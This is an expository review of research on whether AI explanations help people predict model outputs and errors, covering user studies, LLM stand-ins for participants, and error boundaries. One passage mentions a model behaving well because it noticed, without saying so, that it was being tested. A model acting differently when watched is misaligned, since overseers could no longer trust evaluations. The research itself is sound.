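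The way test questions are altered can affect users' prediction accuracy more than explanations do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared seven ways of altering yes-or-no questions. Without explanations, participants' accuracy ranged from 36 to 82 per cent depending on the type of alteration. Adding explanations changed it by −2 to +6 points.

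### Whether prediction shows understanding

The case for judging explanations by prediction can be set out in four steps:

1. Users have to decide when to rely on a system, and for that they need to anticipate its behaviour.
2. They anticipate it by means of a mental model, which is good to the extent that its predictions are correct.
3. An explanation that gives users true and usable information about the system will improve their mental model, and so their predictions.
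4. Anyone can compare a prediction with the system's actual output, whereas the true reasons for an output are usually unknown.

The conclusion is that the improvement in users' predictions measures how much an explanation has helped them understand the system. The first two steps are hard to dispute when applied to users, but the third depends heavily on what counts as "usable". Chen and colleagues give the example of a model's raw weights, which, like the printout discussed earlier, are faithful but don't help a person predict the model. So if predictions don't improve, the explanation may be false, or it may be true but too difficult for those users.

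The conclusion is also stronger than the third step supports. Mayne and colleagues assume that reading a faithful explanation should make people better at predicting what the model does with similar inputs. But an explanation might improve predictions without being faithful. The points system in the previous section predicts all of the lender's decisions, although the lender may never use points. Mayne and colleagues also replaced models' explanations with ones written by unrelated models that had given the same answers. The AI models making the predictions improved nearly as much, even though the substitute explanations could not be based on the internal workings of the model being predicted.

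People can therefore predict a system without understanding why it behaves as it does. Researchers can partly answer this objection by choosing inputs for which the true explanation and its rivals lead to different predictions. The false explanation about low income, for example, fails when the test includes a rich applicant from the wrong postcode. This is a good reason to prefer difficult alterations to easy ones.

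But if two accounts predict the same output for every input, as the points system and the lender's actual rules do, no choice of inputs can distinguish them. Hong and Roth accept this, and do not claim that helping people predict a system makes an explanation faithful. In DARPA's terms, passing a prediction test is good evidence that users know how the system will behave, but weaker evidence that they know its rationale.

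The opposite objection is that a person can understand a process perfectly and still be unable to predict it. Someone who knows everything relevant about a fair die will guess the next roll correctly only one time in six. Language models' answers also depend partly on chance.

Researchers can allow for this by measuring how predictable the system is. Mayne and colleagues ran two language models many times on the same questions and calculated the score of an imaginary predictor that always gives the model's most common answer. Its normalised gain was 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma-3-27B, and no explanation could be expected to do better. The models' own explanations achieved less than half of this, so chance was not the main reason they fell short.

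Another solution is to ask for something more predictable than a single output. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ask whether an edit to a prompt would change how often a model behaves in a certain way. They sample 30 responses to each version of the prompt to find out. They count an edit as effective if the rate changes by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it changes by no more than 15, and they leave out the cases in between.

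Prediction tests need adjusting for long written outputs because nobody can predict them word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that its news summaries should include the key event. Given an article about the opening ceremony of the 2024 Olympics, a user can infer that the summary will mention the ceremony, but not how it will be phrased. Chen and colleagues suggest asking people to pick the real output from a set that includes fakes. The explanation would help them only if the fakes conflicted with it.

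A third objection is that anyone who wants to know what a system will do with an altered input can often just run it, as the loan officer could with a different income. Karvonen and colleagues concede this and say that doing well on their test is not useful in itself, but they defend it as a proxy. Explanations are most valuable where nobody can check them, for instance when developers want to know whether a model behaved well because it had noticed, without saying so, that it was being tested, which no simple edit to the prompt would settle. There is little reason to trust a method of explanation in such cases if it fails on questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues add that success on the proxy is evidence about the harder cases only to the extent that the two are similar.

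Many users cannot run the system to see what it will do. DARPA's test operator has to decide whether to send a vehicle on a mission before seeing how it performs. Even users who can run a system as often as they like have to know which inputs to try, and the loan officer could learn from a good explanation that savings are worth testing. But when users have a specific question and can easily run the system to answer it, the objection is correct and they don't need an explanation.

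### Language models in place of users

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers use AI models as stand-ins for users. Mayne and colleagues, for example, had five AI models predict the answers of 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with and without explanations. This produced more than 1.2 million predictions, far more than any study with human participants could collect.

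Some older studies test explanations by training a new model to imitate the system, with the explanations added to its input. Sun and colleagues used this method to compare scores for words and phrases, relying on earlier work for the assumption that the results reflect how useful the explanations are to people. More recent studies give a language model the same material a human participant would see and ask it to predict what the system will do.

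Evidence on how closely these predictions match people's is mixed. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On yes-or-no questions, pairs of people scored 0.504 on average, and GPT-4 paired with a person scored 0.486. On a second task, predicting which of two responses a model would prefer, the figures were 0.265 for people and 0.296 for GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but this was not a demanding standard, because people did not agree very well, especially on the second task. The older GPT-3 did much worse, scoring 0.339 and 0.058 on the two tasks.

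Hong and Roth found weaker agreement. Their AI judge gave the same yes-or-no prediction as human participants 60.1 per cent of the time without explanations and 59.1 per cent with them. Random yes-or-no guesses would agree about half the time. The difference may be because Chen and colleagues gave people strict rules for drawing inferences and a qualifying exam, which may have made their answers more uniform and easier to imitate.

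The AI judges also benefited far more from explanations. Accuracy rose by about 15 points on average for the stronger judge and 30 for the weaker one, but by only 2 points for the 28 human participants. The comparison is imperfect because the AI judges answered different questions and seem to have been allowed not to guess. Still, anyone who had seen only the AI results would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped people.

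AI models may be better at ranking explanations than at estimating how much each one helps. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, replaced the participants in a study of two types of explanation with seven language models. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, some better than others. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, extended this approach to five earlier studies and 14 models. They compare the models to badly calibrated thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors differ by less than the temperatures do.

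The average correlation between the AI and human rankings was 0.65, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. It ranged from 0.51 in a study of people's willingness to follow advice after a loan refusal to 0.76 in one on film recommendations. These figures are encouraging but rough. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, which a random guess would put in the right order one time in six. The studies also measured different things, such as how willing people were to see a film. Only one, in which people learned to predict the results of a formula for blood alcohol content, resembled a simulation test. Kenny and colleagues recommend the method as a complement to user tests, not a replacement.

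A more basic problem is that an AI model may predict a system's outputs correctly without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Following Hase and Bansal's remedy, they used equal numbers of inputs that the classifier had got right and wrong, so always giving the true label would score 50 per cent. On several datasets, a model scored more than 70 per cent when given only the task and the category names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. To do so, it must have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's wrong answers, perhaps because the same texts mislead both. Adding explanations made little difference, except on harder tasks such as telling anger from annoyance.

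Replacing the category names with "Class 0" and "Class 1" can stop models from solving the task themselves, but Poché and colleagues showed that it creates a new problem. They tested an "explanation" that only named the hidden category, for example by linking Class 0 with the word "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, but it beat every real method they compared it with because it revealed which label was which. They recommend including this kind of empty explanation in every such test, along with more of the system's errors, several different predicting models, and tasks that those models cannot easily solve alone. Their predicting models were fairly small and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

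Stronger models would not necessarily be better substitutes for people. Hase and Bansal's participants forgot what they had read, whereas a language model can keep every example in its prompt. A model can also work through a long explanation that a busy loan officer would give up on. If an explanation improves the model's predictions and the researchers have ruled out leaks, it must contain useful information, but only a test with people can show whether they can use it. *ConSim* (2025), which introduced the testing method that Poché and colleagues re-examined, likewise presents AI predictors as an approximation that can help researchers decide which studies with people are worth running.

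## Whether explanations help people predict classifiers

Few papers on explainable AI test explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned user tests, human evaluations or similar in the title or abstract. The team reviewed these by hand, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested explanations on people, or 0.7 per cent of the total. A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives the number as 126.

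The true share is probably higher, because the search terms did not include "user study", a common name for such tests. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that about one in five involved users. But many of the 128 evaluations were weak. Some researchers only asked people whether they found the output explainable, or compared their explanation with an obviously bad one, and 13 papers did not report the number of participants. Experiments that measure prediction are therefore a small and unusual part of the field.

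### What people learn by watching

People can learn to predict a system without any explanation, just by seeing what it does. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) measured this with an early system that answered questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. The system had some odd quirks, such as sometimes naming the main colour of the whole picture when asked the colour of a small object.

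The researchers recruited 280 online workers and showed each one 100 photographs, all paired with the same question, such as "Is it raining?" During the first 50 photographs, some workers learned after every guess what the system had done. Nobody received this feedback during the last 50, which served as the test.

Some workers predicted whether the system would answer correctly. Without feedback they were right 62.7 per cent of the time, not much better than the 58.3 per cent they would have scored by always expecting a correct answer. Feedback raised their accuracy by 13 percentage points. Other workers predicted the exact answer, and feedback raised their accuracy from 21 to 51 per cent. They would have scored 31 per cent by always giving the system's most common answer to the question, so they had learned more than which answer was most common.

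Explanations made no detectable difference, with or without feedback. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried a chart of the system's confidence in its top five answers (without naming the answers) and two kinds of heat map, which colour the parts of a photograph that mattered most to the output. The result is more discouraging because in most of these conditions workers could see the explanation for the photograph they were being tested on, which should have made the task easier.

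The confidence charts may have contained too little information. When the researchers trained a small program to predict the system's mistakes from the top five confidence figures, the program was right only 61 per cent of the time. With the probabilities of all 1,000 answers it reached 81 per cent, but no worker could have made sense of a chart with 1,000 bars. The researchers also tried the task themselves and found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

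### Tables and short formulas

Hase and Bansal's 2020 experiment, described in the previous section, involved 32 undergraduates who had each taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice with different material, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. In each test, students worked with either film reviews or personal records. A neural network used the personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

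LIME raised the students' accuracy on the personal records by 11 points, from an average of about 71 per cent. This may be because every record has the same features, so a student who learns from one explanation how the model treats an occupation can apply that to later records with the same occupation.

The only other clear gain came from a prototype model, which classifies an input by finding the most similar of a small set of known cases and shows that case as its explanation. Across both kinds of material, it improved students' accuracy by 9.5 points when they predicted the effect of altering an input. It did not help them predict outputs for new inputs. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may be useful only when people can see them next to the input.

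The other three methods had no clear effect. They were anchors, a series of small edits leading to an input with the opposite output, and a combination of all the methods. The combination gave students the most information, but its estimated benefit on the personal records was only 0.3 points.

More information can even do harm. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 online participants. They asked people to guess what price a linear model would predict for New York apartments. The model outputs a price, so it is not a classifier, but the task is otherwise ordinary forward simulation. The model used two or eight features, and people saw either its formula or only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models predicted the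 same price, so only the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula guessed most accurately. Those who saw the eight-feature formula guessed least accurately, worse than people who saw no formula. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result. The eight-feature formula described the model completely and faithfully, but people apparently could not cope with that much detail.

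The short formula stayed on the screen during the test, so anyone willing to do two multiplications and add up the results could work out the answer. Their success demonstrates simulatability in Lipton's original sense, but it does not show that they had formed a mental model they could use later without the formula.

Seeing a formula did not help people catch the model's mistakes either. Both versions of the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see a formula corrected this error less than people who could not. In the fourth experiment, the difference almost disappeared when the researchers added a note saying that the apartment was unusual. People who were busy with the numbers had apparently not noticed the strange layout.

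### Text

On the film reviews, none of Hase and Bansal's five methods clearly helped, with estimated effects ranging from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 3.8. For example, the altered review quoted in the previous section replaced "bittersweet", the only word in the anchor for the original, so the anchor no longer applied and gave students no indication of what the model would do. LIME listed five words for the original review, all with tiny weights, although the edit that reversed the model's output included changes to three of them.

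Arora and colleagues gave people a much better chance to learn. Hase and Bansal's students had trouble remembering the explanations, so Arora and colleagues alternated two practice reviews with one test review. They also let people edit each review and watch the classifier's output change. Each of the 173 participants saw the classifier's output for roughly 225 different texts in a session of about 90 minutes.

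Even so, no explanation clearly improved their predictions, even for a linear classifier, where the explanation was the model's actual weights and not an approximation. People who had seen these weights predicted 54.5 per cent of outputs correctly, compared with 53.1 per cent for people who had not. Researchers often treat linear models as readable by definition, so Arora and colleagues regard this as a stronger negative result than earlier ones. It also fits the apartment experiments, because a review contains far more than eight words and the reader would have to add up their weights.

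The editing task gave a more encouraging result. People became much better at reducing BERT's confidence when they saw a linear surrogate's word weights, highlighted in each practice review, along with lists of its most heavily weighted words. Arora and colleagues also tested the highlights without the lists. In the test, people who had seen only the highlights reversed BERT's output on 21.3 per cent of reviews, compared with 12.4 per cent for people without explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had also seen the lists reversed 31.6 per cent, an improvement that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the lists, which explain the classifier in general, rather than from the highlights in individual reviews.

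### Images

The largest gains came in tasks that used images. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) reused Ribeiro and colleagues' task of telling wolves from huskies, with a classifier that relied on the background. They added a comparison group and asked participants to predict the classifier's decisions. The study had 1,150 online participants across three sets of images.

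For each set, they formed eight groups of about 30 people. One group saw no explanations, and six saw heat maps made by different attribution methods. The last group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture, regardless of the classifier. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new pictures without explanations. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the classifier was wrong about half of the wolves and huskies.

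People without explanations averaged 62 per cent over the three rounds. Those who saw maps from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions that contribute most to a neural network's output, averaged 82 per cent. Two other methods also produced clear gains. The eye-catching maps did not produce clear gains, which suggests the real maps did more than make people look harder.

The second set contained leaves from two plant families that lay people find hard to tell apart. Three methods clearly helped, raising average accuracy from 75 per cent to between 83 and 85 per cent. The third set contained kit foxes and red foxes, and no method helped people with these. They averaged 60 per cent without explanations and between 54 and 60 per cent with them.

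Colin and colleagues propose that a heat map shows where a classifier found its evidence but not what the evidence was. A viewer can guess the rule immediately if the map highlights a snowy background, but if it highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still does not know whether their size, shape or colour mattered. They support this with the finding that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked alike. But this pattern rests on only three sets of images, which also differed in other ways.

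Scores on a common automatic test of faithfulness, which removes the pixels an explanation ranks highest, did not predict which methods would help people. Faithfulness may still matter, because Colin and colleagues compared methods whose maps also differed in appearance and complexity, and either difference could have hidden its effect.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by making up both the classifier and the explanations. They drew jagged graphs and hid a peak or a valley at a random place in each. The imaginary AI put graphs with a peak in class A and graphs with a valley in class B. A heat map marked the relevant stretch of the graph exactly, or was shifted so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it was in the right place. Each of 200 people received one of these four kinds of map, with 20 practice graphs and 20 test graphs.

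| Share of the map in the right place | Average prediction accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so a map that was 70 per cent right was almost useless. The experiment had no group without maps, so it cannot show whether the worst maps misled people or just failed to inform them.

Even perfect maps did not help everyone. Of the 51 people who had them, 23 scored at least 80 per cent, while many others stayed close to chance. Only 12 of those 23 could correctly describe the pattern the AI used. The other 11 could predict the AI but not say why it behaved as it did, like the experienced user in the earlier test case.

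### DARPA's results

DARPA's programme ended in 2021. About 12,700 people took part in its user studies, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by Turek, who took over the programme in 2019. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the other 10,800 worked on their own, for example through online platforms.

These figures come from separate studies, on subjects ranging from medical images to drones and computer games. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) explain in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that the agency had planned to have its research teams tackle common problems, but then decided it would learn more from a variety of approaches and tasks. The results are therefore too different to combine into a single estimate of how much explanations help.

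Turek reports that the programme found explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need them. They help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting them can also hinder performance, as it seems to have done with the eight-feature formula.

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), by a DARPA-funded team at Rutgers University, provides evidence for the second lesson. The team asked people which of two labels, such as "barn" or "flagpole", an image classifier had given a photograph. One group also saw heat maps and four example photographs. The team chose examples that would lead a model standing in for the learner to the classifier's answer.

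Without explanations, people largely assumed that the classifier would answer as they would. They predicted 85.3 per cent of its correct outputs but only 32.5 per cent of its mistakes. With explanations, they predicted 44.0 per cent of the mistakes, but their accuracy on correct outputs fell to 78.9 per cent. Their overall accuracy rose from 49.8 to 55.0 per cent.

The overall gain depends on the choice of photographs, because the classifier got two-thirds of them wrong. If the same rates applied to a classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time, people would predict about 80 per cent of its outputs without explanations and 75 per cent with them. At these rates, explanations improve overall prediction only if the classifier is wrong more than about 36 per cent of the time. A user might still want explanations, since failing to anticipate an error can do much more harm than doubting a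 correct output.

The Rutgers team then tested the approach on seven radiology residents and one medical student in *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021). The AI examined chest X-rays for pneumothorax, in which air collects around a lung and can make it collapse. For each of eight X-rays, participants made their own diagnosis, then studied four explained examples, saw the AI's heat map for that X-ray, and predicted the AI's diagnosis. On average, they predicted six of the eight correctly, compared with four expected from guessing.

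Turek says that radiologists could predict the algorithm better than they could predict the condition. This is weak evidence that the explanations helped. The study had few participants, and none of them predicted the AI's diagnoses without explanations, so there is no baseline. The heat map also showed the AI's estimated probability of pneumothorax at every pixel, and the AI computed its final diagnosis from those probabilities, so a map with a large bright area nearly revealed the diagnosis. Participants did not have this map when they made their own diagnoses, so it is not surprising that they found the AI easier to predict.

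### No effect or too few participants

When researchers report that explanations had no significant effect, the explanations may have been useless, or the study may have been too small to tell. A 95 per cent confidence interval helps to separate these possibilities because it gives, roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the data.

| Study | Comparison | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval |
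|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | LIME or no explanation, personal records | +11.3 | +2.4 to +20.1 |
| Hase and Bansal | LIME or no explanation, film reviews | +1.0 | −8.6 to +10.6 |
| Arora and colleagues | LIME or no explanation, hotel reviews | 0.0 | −5.5 to +5.4 |
| Arora and colleagues | Linear model's weights or no explanation, hotel reviews | +2.3 | −2.1 to +6.7 |
| Baer and colleagues | Maps 85% or 100% right | −6.6 | −14.8 to +1.7 |
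| Baer and colleagues | Maps 55% or 70% right | −1.9 | −7.0 to +3.2 |

Hase and Bansal's results do not establish that LIME works on tables but not on text. The interval for film reviews includes a gain of 10 points, almost as large as the gain they found for personal records. They had to cover ten combinations of method and material, and some had only about three complete tests. Hase and Bansal urge caution and say they may have missed benefits from other methods.

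The positive results also warrant some caution. Hase and Bansal estimated 20 effects by grouping the same predictions in two ways, and two of the effects were significant at the 5 per cent level. Even if no method had worked, they could have expected about one significant effect by chance. The gain from LIME is plausible, but it comes from few students.

Arora and colleagues had about 25 people in each group, and their intervals are narrower. For LIME on hotel reviews, they can rule out an improvement of more than about five points. This is much better evidence that an explanation made little difference, but it covers only one classifier, on a task that people find very hard.

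Before collecting data, Baer and colleagues decided that a difference of 10 points, or two test graphs out of 20, would be large enough to matter. They could rule out a loss that large for the step from 70 to 55 per cent, so they report no meaningful difference there. For the step from 100 to 85 per cent, they could neither detect a loss nor rule out a large one, so they call the result inconclusive. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' finding about explanations is closer to the inconclusive result, because they observed only that the intervals with and without explanations overlapped, which does not prove that the explanations had no effect.

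### What the successful explanations had in common

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies whose results on trust, usability, understanding and performance were often inconsistent. Differences in what people had to learn explain some of the inconsistency in the prediction experiments.

DARPA's lesson that a task must be hard enough is sensible, because people who already predict a system well have little to gain from explanations. But difficulty alone does not explain when heat maps help. In Colin and colleagues' study, people without explanations did about equally well on the wolves and the foxes, at 62 and 60 per cent, yet heat maps added 20 points on the wolves and nothing on the foxes. They helped with the wolves because people could see what was in the highlighted part of a picture and turn it into a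 rule.

The reader's training seems to matter most when an explanation consists of numbers or technical details. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) tested how well human resources managers interpreted a dashboard that assessed job applicants. It found that showing which features had influenced an assessment helped only managers who already knew a lot about AI, while listing the model's detailed criteria made interpretation worse at every level of knowledge. By contrast, Colin and colleagues' online participants needed no technical background to notice snow. Training doesn't guarantee success either, since Hase and Bansal's students had the right background and still gained nothing measurable from most methods.

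General explanations helped people predict new cases only when the explanations were very short, with two features rather than eight. Lists of influential words let people manipulate BERT but not predict its output.

Explanations of single decisions could also help when the reasons for one output came up again in the next. Every picture of a wolf or husky had a background, and every personal record had the same features. *Transferable XAI* (2026) found that what people learn from explanations can carry over to a related task. People who received explanations made better estimates in the second task, and they understood that task best when the explanations showed how its factors related to those of the first. But in film reviews, the words that decide one case may be missing from the next, so readers may be able to reuse little of even a correct explanation.

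## Knowing where a system is strong and where it fails

In most experiments in the previous section, people had to predict what a classifier would output. A user deciding whether to follow a system also needs to predict whether its output will be right, which is a separate ability.

Suppose the invented lender decides 100 applications. It gets all 20 from one branch wrong, because a clerk there typed applicants' details into the wrong columns, and decides the other 80 correctly. One loan officer knows the lender's rule but not about the clerk. This officer can predict all 100 decisions by applying the rule to the files, but will accept the 20 wrong ones. Another officer knows about the clerk but has never seen the rule, and so can tell in advance which 20 decisions will be wrong, but not whether the lender will approve or refuse any particular applicant.

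Because the lender has only two outputs, the officer who knows about the clerk can correct a wrong decision by reversing it. If the lender chose between ten interest rates, an officer who knew that its choice was wrong would still have nine rates to choose from. The two abilities are equivalent only when the user already knows the right answer and can compare it with the predicted output, and such a user seldom needs the system's advice.

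### What makes an error boundary learnable

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, distinguish a model's error boundary from its decision boundary. The error boundary separates the inputs the model gets right from those it gets wrong, while the decision boundary separates inputs by the output they get. The lender's decision boundary separates the applicants it approves from those it refuses, and its error boundary separates the careless branch from the others. Users have to guess at the error boundary from the features they can see, which may not be the ones the model uses. For instance, a doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking a medicine, although the electronic records do not show it.

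Bansal and colleagues built a game to find out which error boundaries people can learn. A simulated AI judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, and players could accept its answer or press a button that computed the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting paid off only if the AI was more than 80 per cent likely to be right. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so players couldn't judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when the AI failed.

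One player faced an AI that was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the player stopped trusting the AI on those, but then lost money on small blue ones. The player learned to distrust the AI on these too, made a mistake on another small red one, and only then began to distrust it on small circles of any colour.

Players scored lower when they needed two descriptions to cover the AI's failures, such as "red squares" and "small circles", than when one was enough. They also tended to score lower when the objects had more visible features. The consistency of the errors mattered even more. In some versions of the game, the AI failed on 100, 85 or 70 per cent of the objects that fitted a description, and never on any others. Players improved steadily in these versions, and eventually nearly all made the best choice. In another version, the AI failed on 85 per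 cent of the objects that fitted and 15 per cent of those that did not. Players barely improved in this version, and only about half made the best choice.

The payments may partly explain that last result. When the AI was wrong 15 per cent of the time, players earned an average of one cent for accepting its answer, compared with four when it was always right, so they had little to gain from learning the boundary. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of the 25 workers in each group to remove spam, so the results describe the more successful players.

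### Telling users about failures

These players had to suffer the consequences of each failure to discover it. A developer who already knows where a system fails can tell its users. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) uses the term "behaviour description" for a statement of how an AI performs on a particular group of inputs. For example, a behaviour description might state that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53 per cent of the time. Like the failure list in the earlier test cases, it need not give reasons.

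Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 online participants for three tasks: telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, labelling satellite images, and naming birds. In each task, some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw descriptions of the AI's behaviour. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. Each participant labelled 30 items. The AI labelled 19 of the 20 ordinary items correctly, but only two of five in one weak group and one of five in another. The weak groups were easy to recognise, such as reviews of fewer than 50 words or two similar species of woodpecker. The descriptions gave the AI's accuracy for that kind of item and appeared whenever one of these ten came up.

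People with the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone, by 6 to 22 percentage points on the reviews (95 per cent confidence interval) and by up to 16 points on the birds. There was no clear difference on the satellite images, where people working alone already scored about 90 per cent. But the descriptions did not clearly raise overall accuracy on any task compared with seeing only the AI's answers. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

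Descriptions seem to help on the weak groups when people can judge those cases well themselves. On the woodpeckers, people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people working without the AI, and the descriptions removed this disadvantage. Once warned, people could tell the two species apart by looking at the picture. On the weak groups of reviews, the descriptions made no clear difference, probably because people are bad at spotting fake reviews themselves.

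Yet participants could simply have reversed the AI's answers on the kinds of review where it was weak, since a review has only two possible labels. The AI correctly labelled one in five of the reviews with more than three exclamation marks, so reversing its answer every time would have been correct for four in five. Someone who did this on both weak groups and accepted the AI's answers on ordinary reviews would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87 per cent. On average, participants scored below the 73 per cent they would have got by accepting every answer.

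Behaviour descriptions depend on somebody finding the weak groups. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated this step in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their program uses records of people's decisions with and without an AI to look for groups of similar inputs on which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model describes each group in words. The program then searches for counterexamples, either inputs outside the group that fit the description or inputs inside the group that don't, and the language model revises the description. For example, one first draft mentioned highways at night, and the language model added that there was little traffic after a comparison with a busy city street.

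Each description comes with a rule to either use the AI's answer or ignore it. Users learn the rules in a short course. They try an example from each group, find out whether they and the AI were right, and then see the rule and how accurate people and the AI each are on that group.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the course on two tasks. In one, about 50 people per group looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. In the other, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some people saw a recommendation beside each item that fitted a rule, either in addition to the course or instead of it.

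| Who decided, and with what help | Accuracy, traffic lights | Accuracy, exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI and the course | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with the AI, the course and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the traffic lights, the course raised accuracy by 5.4 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that the rules themselves caused the gain. Other participants took a simpler course that used weak groups found by an older method, and they scored 80.4 per cent. The 2.2-point gap between the two courses could easily be due to chance.

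The course made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people already had enough information without it, because GPT-3.5 was so much better than they were and its one-sentence explanations often expressed uncertainty. On these questions, the recommendations seem to have made the decisions of people who hadn't taken the course worse, although that could be chance. Like Cabrera and colleagues, the researchers measured the accuracy of people's final decisions and did not ask them to predict the AI's errors, so neither study shows directly how well people had learned the error boundary.

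### Why people misjudge language models

Most users of a language model never take a course; they ask it a few questions and draw their own conclusions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this way of generalising the human generalisation function. They asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked again. This produced 18,972 examples from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

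For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The changes they did make followed regular patterns, and a BERT model trained on their responses could predict fairly well which pairs would change someone's mind. People seem to judge a language model much as they judge a person, whose success at one task is evidence of skill at similar or easier ones. For a language model, that inference can be badly wrong. Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic problem. It also tracked which positions football players had swapped, then failed an almost identical question about the same team.

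A more capable model can perform worse in use if people misjudge what it can do. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. If users recognise the first model's limits, they will give it only arithmetic, and it will always be right. If they assume the second model can do all mathematics and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it will be wrong a third of the time.

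To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched their answers. For each question the score is:

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, b is the user's estimate of the chance that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. The reported score is the average, scaled to run from 0 to 1. BERT, rather than people, estimated b. With α at 1, which suits a user who relies on the model whenever success seems more likely than failure, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. With α at 99, which suits a user who wants to be 99 per cent sure of a correct answer, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

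Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can make people overconfident when mistakes matter a lot, but the reversal is very small. When α is that high, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. On those questions, the simulated users gave GPT-4 about a 62 per cent chance of success and Alpaca about 61 per cent. The estimates rest on only 500 sampled pairs of questions. They are better evidence that people would overestimate all eight models on the questions the models get wrong than that people would overestimate GPT-4 most.

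Users would have less trouble if language models at least never failed at tasks people find easy. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this was true of 32 models from three families, using addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing. The researchers rated each question's difficulty on a scale based on how often people expected an average person to fail, and tried 15 wordings of each task.

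All the models did worse as difficulty rose, so people's sense of difficulty was useful for predicting errors. But no model was fully reliable at any level of difficulty, except GPT-4 on the easiest science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and showed no clear improvement on easy ones. Newer models were also less likely to decline to answer and more likely to give plausible wrong answers. People checking the answers to difficult questions frequently missed the mistakes.

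Current models still fail at simple tasks, though much less often. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 short problems, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The problems came in sets of four close variants, and at least three of four people had solved one problem from each set without tools. The researchers ran each problem several times and calculated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

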